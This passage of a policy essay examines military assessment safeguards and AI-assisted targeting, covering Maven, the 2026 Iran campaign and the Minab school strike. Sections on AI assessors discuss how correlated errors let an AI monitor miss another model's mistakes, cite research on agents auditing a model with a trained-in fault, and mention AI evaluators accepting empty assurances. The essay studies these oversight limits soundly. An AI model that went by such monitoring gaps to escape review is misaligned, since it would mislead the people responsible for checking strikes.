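Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to AI. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now also called, issued a strategy in which he called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Air University quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

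This argument has some force. A year-old model may be much weaker than an opponent's, and soldiers can die while a useful system waits for approval. Early use can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. In June, Trump added in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors were deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that AI could make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

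But this is mainly an argument against checks that come before a system enters service. An assessment cell works during the operation, so it need not delay fielding a system, and cutting it saves money but very little time.

The strategy also introduces indicators that need independent checking. Hegseth ordered metrics for how much people use AI systems and how much those systems help their missions, and said future resource decisions would rest mainly on these metrics. Usage is easy to raise, since an office can send routine memos through a chatbot. Mission impact is a better measure, but Hegseth told the office in charge of speeding up adoption to define both metrics.

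The June memorandum calls for more assurance than the January strategy does. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of old barriers long overdue, but they object that Trump directed no funding to assurance and named no office responsible for it.

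The memorandum's text supports only part of this criticism. Trump gave the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance. He gave the same officials the same deadline for standard testing methods. The memorandum therefore names the people who write the rules, but no single office that must apply them to each system. All three officials also lead organisations that use these systems, so none is independent in the way that an assessment cell should be. (Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day rule for new models to the memorandum, but it comes from the January strategy.)

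In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials read the memorandum more favourably. Vinh Nguyen thinks it requires both speed and safeguards, with the government building its own means of testing. Michael Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

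### The right to publish

An assessor who reports only to ministers depends on them to act. Reporting to the legislature or the public gives other people a chance to object and makes it harder for officials to rewrite an assessment without anyone noticing.

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 and required it to report every quarter. But the district-control ratings it published came from the military command, which could withhold them. In 2017 the command classified figures on Afghan forces' casualties and strength at the Afghan government's request. In January 2018 SIGAR said the Pentagon had told it not to publish the district ratings, an instruction the military then called a mistake. The following year the command stopped producing the ratings. SIGAR could tell Congress they had ended, but it had no way to replace them.

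Publication also has drawbacks. The enemy can read the reports, and once a held-out indicator makes the news, it starts to influence the force's decisions. In the invented operation, the cell could brief the legislative committee privately every month and publish the full series just before each renewal vote. If anyone ended a series or cut off the cell's data, the cell would announce it immediately.

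### What outsiders can establish about Maven in Somalia

When official assessors publish little, outside groups try to provide the missing information. Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses AI to find possible targets in drone footage and other data. The journalist Katrina Manson reported that it reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses the records of Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

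| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in four.

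Maven's role in this is unknown. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. A faster targeting system should increase the number of strikes, but so should looser rules. Shabibi acknowledges that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either.

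An assessment cell with access to the strike logs could do much better by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules.

Outsiders are better at establishing individual facts. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted, in a report required by Congress, that two American strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians. Outside investigators had already documented both strikes, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Pentagon also admitted one civilian casualty from strikes in Iraq for which Maven had helped identify targets. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

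### The power to suspend an indicator

A cell that finds a bad indicator can recommend that commanders stop using it or, if the cabinet allows it, suspend the indicator. A suspended indicator would no longer count towards any ranking or reward, but the cell would keep collecting and reporting it. The power to suspend seems to have no military precedent, so the arguments about it have to come from the invented operation.

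The main advantage is early warning. In the example above, the survey showed signs of a problem two months before the cabinet's written test for failure could have. The force struck about 80 launchers a month, so waiting for that test would have meant around 160 more strikes based on a doubtful metric.

Commanders would object that unelected analysts were interfering with operations. The enemy might also learn to trigger a suspension, for example by frightening families into staying away. The cell would lose some of its neutrality, because units would have a reason to influence readings that could stop their strikes.

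False alarms are also a problem. Suppose the cell checks five indicators each month, each against its own held-out figure, and suspends any whose gap exceeds a 95 percent margin of error. Even if nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one suspension in six months is 53 percent, assuming the errors are independent. If the cell suspends an indicator only after two bad months in a row, the chance falls below 2 percent, but the cell takes a month longer to act on a real problem.

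The cabinet could have each suspension end after 14 days unless ministers confirm it. The program also needs a fallback while its score is suspended. It could nominate only launchers that are preparing to fire, and officers would choose any others themselves. Air and missile defence should be exempt from both suspensions and daily ceilings.

### When the assessor is also an AI

The Pentagon's civilian protection center is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, according to The Intercept. The center's staff of nine can't watch every strike video, and neither could the 20 people in the hypothetical cell. But an AI assessor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. If an assessment office gave the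 same model the same images, the model would probably repeat its earlier mistakes, such as identifying a decoy as a real target.

Research on language models suggests this is a serious problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges favour models that resemble them.

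The 2026 studies of AI judges described earlier measured the correlation between models' errors, which makes it possible to estimate how much an AI assessor would miss. Suppose the targeting system misreads 10 percent of strikes, and so does the assessor. If the correlation between their errors is r, the assessor misses a share of the system's mistakes equal to

0.1 + 0.9r

| Relationship between the two models | Correlation | Mistakes the assessor catches, out of 100 |
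|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 90 |
| Different model families (SynthAVE) | 0.34 | 59 |
| Average among nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 55 |
| Same model family (SynthAVE) | 0.53 | 42 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 0 |

These correlations come from judging sentences and labelling products, so the figures for drone video could be higher or lower. The assessor's reported accuracy would be 90 percent in every row, so a ministry that looked only at accuracy would not see the difference.

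Buying a different model helps somewhat, and the Pentagon has had more to choose from since May 2026, when it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Using different data should help more. Two models from different companies may both mistake a good decoy for a launcher, but an inspector who walks up to it won't. In the invented operation, the AI assessor could work from inspectors' notes and telephone interviews, while the targeting system works from drone video.

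The cell should also measure the overlap directly. It could collect 50 targeting-system mistakes that inspectors have confirmed on the ground and count how many the assessor catches. If the assessor caught 28, its estimated catch rate would be 56 percent, give or take 14 percentage points. That would be precise enough to show that the assessor was far from independent.

### Lost access and ignored reports

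Sceptics say that independent cells lose access to information and that leaders then ignore them, and there is plenty of evidence for this. In 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty figures and civilian-harm assessments for its strikes in Somalia, according to *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed*. SIGAR stopped receiving district ratings. When the Pentagon's inspector general asked in 2026 for a plan to comply with the law on civilian casualties, the department's policy chief disagreed that it needed one.

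Commanders will share more data with a cell that is useful to them, such as one that passes on urgent warnings and families' reasons for staying away. They may stop cooperating after a bad report, however, so the cabinet should also make access a condition of the operation. For example, a command's ranking program could lose its permission to nominate targets if the cell went 14 days without receiving complete strike logs. The defence minister could extend the permission in writing if the enemy had cut the data link.

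Making leaders listen is harder. Butt's report succeeded partly because Churchill took its findings seriously. If officials are only required to reply, they can just say they disagree, as the policy chief did. A stronger rule would bar the cabinet from voting to renew the operation until the legislature had received the cell's report and the government's written answer. Ministers could still reject the findings and renew the operation, but legislators would know how many families had gone home before deciding whether to keep funding it.

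## Running a qualitative red-team review

By the fourth month of the hypothetical operation, the launcher count was still rising, but the number of residents at home had stopped growing. The gap could be due to decoys, which would call for better intelligence; to frightened families, which would call for fewer strikes; or to the school year, which would call only for patience.

A red-team review is a structured attempt by people not involved in a plan to show how the plan or its indicators could be wrong. In a qualitative review, they work mostly from reports, recordings and interviews. They ask whether the theory connecting the force's actions to the objective still holds, in this case whether destroying launchers reduces rocket fire and whether less rocket fire brings families home. They also ask how the indicator could keep rising while the objective gets further away.

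### Junk arithmetic and the failure cycle

Much of the argument for such reviews comes from analysts who worked on assessments in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Naval War College (2011) published two of their critiques together, one by Stephen Downes-Martin and one by Jonathan Schroden, who later co-wrote *Are We Winning?*.

Downes-Martin spent six weeks in Afghanistan in 2010 as an adviser to a Marine headquarters. He saw staffs rate conditions from one to five and average the ratings, which he called "junk arithmetic" because such ratings show only which conditions are better or worse, not by how much. American officers' pay grades also show only an order. A captain is grade three, a major is grade four and a brigadier general is grade seven, but a captain and a major together are not equivalent to a brigadier general.

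Downes-Martin found other errors that hid what commanders most needed to know. One assessment described the Afghan police as "nearly 100 percent filled" because a surplus of patrolmen cancelled out a shortage of officers and sergeants. One staff proposed scoring a district as "on the fence" when its people were evenly split between supporters of the government and supporters of the insurgents. District polls had a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but staffs often ignored it and reported smaller changes as trends, and one dashboard could not show a trend as unknown. Downes-Martin would ignore changes of less than about 20 points, which is stricter than necessary because the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 14 points.

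The people who supplied the data had little faith in it. When a colonel asked troops whether they collected all the metrics or made some up, they shuffled their feet and asked, "Is this a trick question, sir?"

Schroden doubted that better metrics would solve the problem. He described a "failure cycle" in which vague doctrine leads to untrained assessors, who produce poor assessments. Commanders lose interest in the assessments, so nobody with influence presses for better doctrine. He recommended that the military stop doing operations assessments until it had fixed the whole cycle. Downes-Martin thought regional commanders could fix their own assessments straight away.

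RAND analyst Ben Connable wanted assessments to keep local context. Strategic Studies Quarterly's reviewer compared centralised averaging to mixing paints, which "come up brown every time". Under Connable's proposed method, contextual assessment, units that know an area write an account of it, and each higher headquarters builds its assessment from these accounts instead of from averages.

### What numbers are still good for

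All three writers reject combined scores and coloured maps, but they disagree about what numbers can do. Schroden wants numbers and written evidence used together. He also wants more data on what friendly forces do, because without it nobody can connect those forces' actions to changes around them. Connable objects mainly to adding up figures from places where they mean different things.

Downes-Martin is the strictest: he would let commanders consider numbers but not compute progress from them, because nobody has a tested theory for calculating the outcome of an insurgency from its metrics. He would ask patrols to report on a topic and include whatever figures they can. He compares the commander to a gunner in the early 1600s, who could measure the powder and the angle of the barrel but had to judge where the shot would land, because Newton had not yet worked out the laws of motion.

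This is a good reason to distrust the launcher count, whose connection to families' decisions is a guess. It is a weaker objection to the survey of residents, which directly measures most of what the cabinet wants. The cabinet can compare 10,100 with 36,000 without a theory of insurgency, but it needs one to forecast whether the families will stay.

These critiques rest on experience, which in Schroden's case was about five years. Neither he nor Downes-Martin compared forecasts based on narratives with forecasts based on numbers, so their articles show that the numerical assessments were bad but not that narrative ones would have been more accurate.

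### A procedure

The review has about five reviewers, and the cabinet picks them because a commander would be tempted to choose lenient ones. None of them should have worked on the plan, and at least one should have objected to it before anyone proposed a review.

The red team receives the raw reports as well as the dashboards, because a dashboard shows only what someone has already decided to collect. A National Institute for Public Policy article (2024) on Israel's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October 2023 describes how analysts' view of the world determines what information they request, which then confirms that view.

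Software can add to the problem. *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) describes an internal inquiry by Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. New technology gave analysts a common pool of data but ended the practice of sending assessments directly to senior officers. Analysts had to know what to search for, and one junior analyst, who did not know the technical term for a certain kind of data, missed signs of unusual activity in Gaza.

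The reviewers then write the most plausible story of how the operation fails. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a technique that can help, called "What If?". Analysts assume that a surprising event has happened and work backwards to the signs that would have preceded it. The reviewers could assume that it is day 180, the force has destroyed more than 400 launchers, and the families who went home have left again.

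The commander has a week to answer in writing. He says which claims he accepts, what evidence contradicts the others and what result would change his mind. The cabinet then receives both texts unedited. Downes-Martin recommended a similar contest, in which one team argues that the operation will succeed, another that it will fail, and a senior assessor decides. All three would address how likely the desired conditions are to last if military operations stop on a given date.

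### Reviewing the launcher count

The cabinet orders a review at the end of the fourth month, after two bad survey results in a row. The reviewers first write down what they would expect to find if each explanation were true. They then watch the recordings of all 50 strikes from the first month and all 80 from the fourth, and read interviews with 40 families who have stayed away.

| Explanation | What the reviewers should find | What they find |
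|---|---|---|
| The militia is using decoys | Fewer targets burn, and rocket fire stops falling | Rockets or fuel burned after 40 of 50 strikes in month 1 and 20 of 80 in month 4; rocket fire has stayed at 25 a week since month 2 |
| Strikes are frightening families | Strikes are moving closer to homes or roads | Strikes within two kilometres of the road home rose from 6 of 50 to 44 of 80; 21 of the 40 families mention them |
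| Parents are waiting for the school year to end | Households without children are returning | Households without children stay away just as often |

If every target in the first month was real, about 80 percent of real launchers burn when hit. At that rate, the 20 fires in the fourth month would mean that only about 25 of the 80 targets were real. The reviewers note that the militia may instead have begun to store its rockets away from its launchers.

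Their story of failure combines the first two explanations. The militia has placed cheap decoys near the road, where drones easily find them. Every decoy draws a strike, which closes the road for the night and convinces families that the war is still going on. The same strikes that raise the launcher count keep people away, and the militia can raise the count whenever it likes.

The reviewers propose a three-week test in which the force would strike near the road only at launchers that are preparing to fire. If their explanation is right, families should start returning and rocket fire should stay at about 25 a week.

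The commander accepts that many targets were decoys but defends the strikes near the road. Launchers there are the closest to the district, so their rockets give families the least warning. The reviewers had not considered this. He suggests running the test along only half of the road, and the cabinet agrees. The review takes two weeks, the answer one and the test three, so the result arrives at about day 162, in time for the renewal vote on day 180.

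His copy of the review includes the families' reasons but not the survey totals, which remain held out.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that a government would do better to find someone who really disagrees with the plan than to order an officer to argue against it.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three others, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third also agreed in one version, sincerely favoured a high award in another, and in the last argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. People who faced the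 devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

A follow-up experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including one who, as the others knew, believed the position he was defending. A cabinet should therefore let a sincere critic speak for himself rather than assign him a role.

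Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information less one-sidedly than groups that relied on a devil's advocate. Assigned roles may still be better than nothing. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a counter-plan. All these experiments involved short tasks with no careers at stake, so they provide little evidence about what happens to an officer who keeps disagreeing with his general.

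American intelligence managers raised some of the same concerns when CIA director William Colby tried to create a formal challenge procedure after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the interviews Colby's staff conducted. Some managers said that playing devil's advocate drives people to extreme positions. Another asked what policymakers could do with the result except worry about it. The options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any effect, and Colby's proposal led to no firm decision. Even so, some sceptics thought a challenge worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences, as it would in a vote on whether to continue a war.

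### Israel's review unit

Israel created a permanent unit within military intelligence to challenge prevailing assessments. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, had recommended it after Israel's intelligence services failed to foresee the 1973 attack by Egypt and Syria. Fifty years later, the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell.

In September 2023, the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, wanted to keep things quiet. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit disagreed. He wrote to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, according to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He made the same case at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before Hamas attacked.

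His warning was right but general. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. In the published extracts, he did not predict a mass invasion. According to The Jerusalem Post, military inquiries later concluded that the primary failure, at every level, was not considering that possibility.

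Other people had more specific evidence. Border sentries reported men with maps examining the fence, at first once or twice a week, then daily, then almost constantly. Commanders dismissed the reports, and one threatened a sentry with a court-martial. A sergeant in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas was rehearsing a captured attack plan that the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and a senior officer told her it sounded "imaginary". The head of the review unit had access to leaders, and a review that combined that officer's argument about Hamas's motives with the sentries' and sergeant's evidence of its preparations would have made a stronger case than either alone.

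Hanauer and Connell doubt that even a larger review unit would have persuaded leaders who were so sure of their view. They found no request from senior leaders for a sceptical analysis until the morning of the attack, when the chief of staff asked for one after an aide woke him at 3:30. Requiring officers to answer in writing might have helped, because they would have had to explain why the sentries' reports were consistent with a quiet Gaza. Wagner similarly argues that any assessment that discounts such warnings should include its reasoning.

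This account depends partly on a letter the unit's head wrote two months after the attack. Wagner also suspects that someone chose the leaks about military intelligence to keep attention on the army's failures instead of the politicians'. An inquiry would need the unit's full record, including any false alarms, to judge whether leaders were unreasonable to discount the unit.

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends training all analysts to challenge assumptions instead of relying on a few official contrarians. Nemeth's results support this, since an analyst who changes her mind while challenging assumptions becomes a sincere dissenter.

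### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read thousands of patrol reports overnight and, unlike an officer, has no promotion at stake. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested AI agents on the related task of finding a fault deliberately trained into another model. A single agent identified the underlying cause in only 13 percent of attempts, partly because it got stuck on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and combined the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but the result suggests running several separate reviews and then combining their findings.

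An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the targeting system. It might also wrongly accept a commander's confident report, much as the AI evaluators in Rentschler and Roberts's account accepted empty assurances.

Nemeth's experiments also suggest that officers may dismiss objections from a model told to attack the plan, because it is an assigned devil's advocate, although applying the experiments to software is an extrapolation. The model may be more useful for finding evidence. It could search the raw reports for those that contradict the theory and list their file numbers, so that human reviewers can read the originals and write the story themselves. To check how thorough the search is, the assessment cell could hide 20 contradictory reports among 5,000 ordinary ones and count how many the model finds. Staff would have to remove the planted reports before the reviewers used the results.

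### Slanted stories

Commanders can object that a narrative is as easy to slant as a number and harder to audit, because nobody can recalculate a judgement from the data as they could an average.

The Israeli case supports this objection. The belief that Hamas wanted quiet was itself a narrative, and Wagner describes an intelligence service that valued intuition over structured methods. A weekly count of visits to the fence might have helped the sentries more than another essay would have. Mushen and Schroden also report that some commanders shaped whole assessments, not just the choice of metrics, to fit their message.

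A review therefore needs rules that let others check it. By "narrative", Schroden and Connable mean something like a research paper with sources, not just a written opinion. In the invented operation, each claim would cite a numbered recording or interview, and an auditor would check a random sample of the citations. Two people would separately sort the 40 families' reasons for staying away. If they often disagreed, the reviewers would have to define the categories more clearly. Because an account can be slanted even when every statement in it is true, the auditor would also read some reports that the reviewers did not cite.

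Reviewers and commanders should also attach probabilities to their predictions. American intelligence agencies already do something similar by using "very likely" in their reports to mean a chance of roughly 80 percent, according to Hanauer and Connell. If a reviewer makes 20 separate predictions at 80 percent, about 16 should come true. If only 11 do, the reviewer is almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose probabilities were accurate would do that badly only about one time in 100. One operation may not produce 20 predictions, so the assessment cell would have to keep the reviews and the commanders' answers and score them across several operations.

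## Keeping the safeguards working at operational tempo

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions. The red-team review in the invented operation took six weeks, including the commander's answer and the test. At its usual pace, the force would strike about 110 launchers in that time. In the spring of 2026, American forces in Iran hit that many targets every eight hours. At a tempo like that, some safeguards have too few reviewers and others produce findings too late.

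Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day have 14,400 minutes between them. Kane and Chaudhry put the first day in Iran at roughly 1,000 targets and cite a book on Project Maven for a pace of 5,000 in one day. The right-hand column of the table assumes, as before, that a proper check takes 20 minutes.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
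| 342 (average in Iran over 38 days) | 42 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 28 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 139 |

A reviewer with 42 minutes per target can find a recent satellite image, compare it with the file and ask a colleague about anything odd, but one with less than three minutes has time only to read the software's summary and agree with it. Both figures are generous because they assume that reviewers take no breaks and that each target has only one reviewer.

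A force that chooses when a war starts can check its first targets in advance. At an hour per target, the same 20 people would need just over four days to check 1,000 targets. Targets that turn up once the fighting has begun are harder to check, because nobody could have done it beforehand.

### Safeguards that run on their own clock

Checking each target and asking a senior officer to approve the riskiest strikes both take more work as the number of targets grows. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes another such check from British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully carry out a strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need. The policy adviser's judgment connects single strikes to the political objective, but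 it is hard to speed up because it can't be reduced to a fixed rule.

The written objective, the survey of residents, the red-team review and the renewal vote take the same amount of work at any tempo. But a fast force does much more between checks, which makes these safeguards weaker.

| Safeguard | Days it takes | Strikes meanwhile at 80 a month | Strikes meanwhile at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
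| Monthly survey | 30 | 80 | 10,300 |
| Red-team review, answer and test | 42 | 112 | 14,400 |
| Renewal vote | 180 | 480 | 61,600 |

The main American campaign in Iran lasted 38 days, so a six-week review started on the first day would have outlasted it. A cabinet that expects a fast campaign should therefore do most of this work beforehand. It can write down the objective and what would count as evidence of failure, run a first survey and have a red team attack the plan. Once the campaign starts, it can survey residents weekly instead of monthly. Doing a quarter of the interviews each time would keep the cost about the same, but in the invented operation the margin of error would double from 1,000 residents to 2,000.

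### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, put the total at 5,500 on 11 March. These figures imply that the pace fell to about 410 targets a day between the first day and 11 March, and to about 290 a day after that.

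*A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026), a critical account, shows that the stated aims also changed quickly. On the first day, President Trump wrote that the bombing would continue as long as it took to bring peace to the Middle East and the world. Two days later, he put destroying Iran's missile capabilities first. On 11 March, he said the United States had won. Cooper later said his forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power outside its borders.

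In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Turse (2026) argues in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* that the memorandum gained the United States nothing, because ships could use the Strait of Hormuz again but there was still no agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Holland and Alashray (2026) report in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that in July Trump declared the accompanying ceasefire over and the United States stepped up its demands that Iran stop attacking ships in the strait. American forces were now fighting for safe passage through a strait that had been open before the war.

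After two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM chief Cooper recommended stopping. O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that Cooper had found the list of targets in Iran mostly exhausted. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) gives a fuller version of the same Axios report, in which he meant only the list for the two-week campaign. A fifth of the targets identified for Epic Fury remained, or about 3,250 if all 13,000 targets struck in the spring were among those identified.

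Cooper argued that the limited strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that more of them would serve no purpose without a return to major combat. His reasoning resembles the earlier rule for closing a target list when another target would add little, although he had no formal rule to follow. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July, for other reasons as well. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned that air-defence interceptors were running short, and Oman was trying to broker a deal. Vice President JD Vance and Caine also raised concerns at the White House that day about escalation, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026).

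The war was still going on in early December, when ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, an American blockade of Iran's ports and continuing but less intense strikes by both sides. Iran still claimed to control the strait and to be attacking ships. O'Connor reports that few tankers were risking the passage in late November, and both Trump and Vance had acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' midterm losses.

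### What the software did

Palantir's Maven Smart System brings data from many sources together on one screen. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists the tasks for which militaries use AI tools on such a platform, including combining intelligence, identifying and tracking objects, comparing courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. The paper disputes the popular picture of a machine that takes in raw data and produces finished, approved targets.

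The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Kane and Chaudhry describe a larger role that includes generating the targets. Cooper says that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

He may be right about who decides, but that doesn't settle how carefully they decide. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Also, if the same platform helps choose a target, estimate the harm and assess the result, one wrong entry in its data can mislead people at all three stages.

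### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

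American media reported some of the Pentagon investigators' findings on the strike on an Iranian primary school in September, and ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises them. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

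The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

Most of this account comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. The best-supported claims are that American forces hit the school and that their information was out of date. By March, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Nothing published shows that an AI model picked the school. The RUSI researchers call the strike a human error, which is consistent with the outdated records, but staff were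 also relying on software for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform.

A change of priorities may have made the old records more dangerous. Trump had made Iran's navy a top target, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to other countries, according to The New York Times. When leaders suddenly value one kind of target more, planners turn to files that nobody has been updating. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing The Washington Post, adds that officials reportedly put hundreds of new locations on potential target lists in the weeks before the war. The United States had helped choose when the war would start, so it could have waited a few days to check those locations.

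Speed also can't explain why the military didn't finish assessing the strike afterwards. The American military assesses bomb damage in three stages. The first two establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, and staff completed them within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the intelligence to judge how the strike affected the wider mission. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had still not ordered this stage in early July, four months after the strike.

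A US official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced the DIA's review because the inquiry had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. This reason has some merit, since the DIA might have been reviewing its own mistakes. But CENTCOM also restricted access to what the investigators learned in interviews, so officers who were still planning strikes couldn't use it. CNN's sources gave another reason for the missing review. They said leaders didn't want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

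### Bad indicators or a bad strategy

A strategy fails when its theory of how force will achieve the objective is wrong, even if everyone measures the results accurately. This differs from an indicator failure, in which the indicator misleads the people who use it. Asking what leaders would have done with perfect indicators helps tell the two apart.

In the Iran case, the White House already had good information about the outcome, since anyone could see that few tankers were using the strait and that Iran was still firing. A secret survey of shipping would have added little, which suggests that the main failure was one of strategy. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with help from AI.

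Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, gives indicators a larger role. He told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring success. He may be right, but the outcome alone doesn't prove it, because leaders who never looked at a target count could have made the same bet on air power. Cooper, for one, considered more than the count in July.

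The changing aims did at least as much damage. Thirteen thousand targets may be a reasonable sign of progress against Iran's missiles, a poor one for shipping, and no sign of peace in the Middle East. Without a terminal objective, officials could always choose the aim that suited the number they had. The failure at Minab was different because the file on the site was wrong. The target count contributed only if commanders hurried because they wanted a long target list, as the reports of "expediency" suggest.

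### Twenty seconds a target in Gaza

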